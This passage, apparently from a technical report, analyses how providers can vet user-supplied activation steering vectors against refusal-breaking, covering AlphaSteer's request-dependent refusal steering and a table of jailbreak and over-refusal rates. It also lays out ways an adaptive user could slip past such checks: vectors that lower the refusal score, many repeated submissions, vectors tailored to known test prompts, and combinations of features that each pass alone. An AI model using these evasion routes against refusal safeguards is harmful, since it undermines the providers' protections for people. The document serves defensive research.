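### A refusal vector that depends on the request

The provider can avoid that limitation by adding refusal steering of its own, which changes with the request. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, calculate the push from the activation h. They describe the calculation with a matrix, but because they train it to produce the same refusal direction for every harmful prompt, it amounts to

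h' = h + λ (w · h) r

where λ sets the strength and w·h is a learned score, close to 0 for harmless prompts and to 1 for harmful ones. To find w, they first identify the directions in which activations for harmless prompts hardly vary from zero. They then fit the score using only those directions, so that it stays small on harmless prompts.

They tested it on seven kinds of jailbreak and on harmless requests that look dangerous, and compared it with adding r to every request.

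| Model | Jailbreaks refused: no steering | AlphaSteer | r every time | Harmless requests answered: no steering | AlphaSteer | r every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 92% | 100% | 92% | 91% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% | 97% | 100% | 97% | 96% | 72% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25% | 98% | 99% | 82% | 79% | 6% |

Scores on mathematics changed by at most 3 points. Sheng and colleagues caution that the method's effect on large reasoning models is unknown.

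The provider has to fit w only once for each steered layer, so no training is necessary when a user uploads a vector. However, Sheng and colleagues tested the method against prompts, without a user's steering vector in place. If the user's push αv comes first, the score becomes

w · (h + αv) = w · h + α (w · v)

A vector with a negative w·v therefore weakens the provider's defence, while one with a positive w·v can trigger it on harmless requests. The provider can remove this effect at the steered layer by calculating the score before adding the user's vector, or by subtracting the vector's component along w. Later layers are harder to protect because their activations already reflect the user's steering.

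### What approval means against an adaptive user

Li and Kasneci tested only vectors made in good faith. The attacks they call adaptive rewrite only the prompt. The experiments with STEER-BIND and AlphaSteer also use only prompt attacks. Aidakhmetov and colleagues did test orthogonalisation on deliberately tampered vectors. Apparently nobody has tested the learned correction on such vectors, so its better results may not hold against a hostile user.

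The correction would also depend on what the user says a vector is for, because it preserves the intended effect. If the stated purpose is to make the model more willing to help, that effect may include the weaker refusal that the provider wants to remove. The provider should therefore run a full behavioural test on the corrected vector as well.

Repeated submissions make the test less reliable. A vector that breaks 5% of refusals has a 0.6% chance of passing 100 tests, but a user who submits 100 different such vectors has about a 45% chance of getting at least one approved. The provider can limit submissions and require more tests from users who have already had several vectors rejected. It should also keep its test requests private and replace some of them regularly, because a user who knows the requests can choose a vector that preserves refusals on them but breaks refusals on others.

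Even if no one tries to evade the test, passing it is evidence only about requests like those tested. Of the 1,000 SAE features that Korznikov and colleagues tried on Llama, 183 broke none of the 100 refusals. A zero-failure rule would approve all 183, although each could still plausibly break up to 3% of similar refusals. Features that broke the refusal of one harmful request often failed on another, so the test may not include the requests for which a feature is dangerous. Li and Kasneci's success with new kinds of jailbreak is encouraging, but they left multilingual prompts out of their training set. A provider with users in many languages would need to test multilingual prompts separately.

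Approving vectors one at a time also says little about their sums. Suppose the model stops refusing a request when its refusal component falls by 1, and each of two features lowers it by 0.6. Both pass the test alone, and together they lower it by 1.2 and break the refusal. The roughly 45,900 features left in Goodfire's smaller dictionary make

45,900 × 45,899 / 2 ≈ 1.05 billion

pairs, before counting different strengths or combinations of three. Testing each pair on 300 requests would take over 300 billion answers. Sampling helps less than one might hope. If a provider tested 3,000 random pairs and found no bad ones, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all pairs were bad, which still leaves room for about a million of them.

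The provider can instead test each combination when a user first asks for it, and keep the result for later users. A delay of some minutes hardly matters to a developer who uses one setting for months, but testing on request is impractical for someone moving sliders in a chat window, where every small adjustment creates a new vector. For those users, the provider could offer a limited set of combinations it has already tested, or run a very short test and check the model's answers for harmful content.
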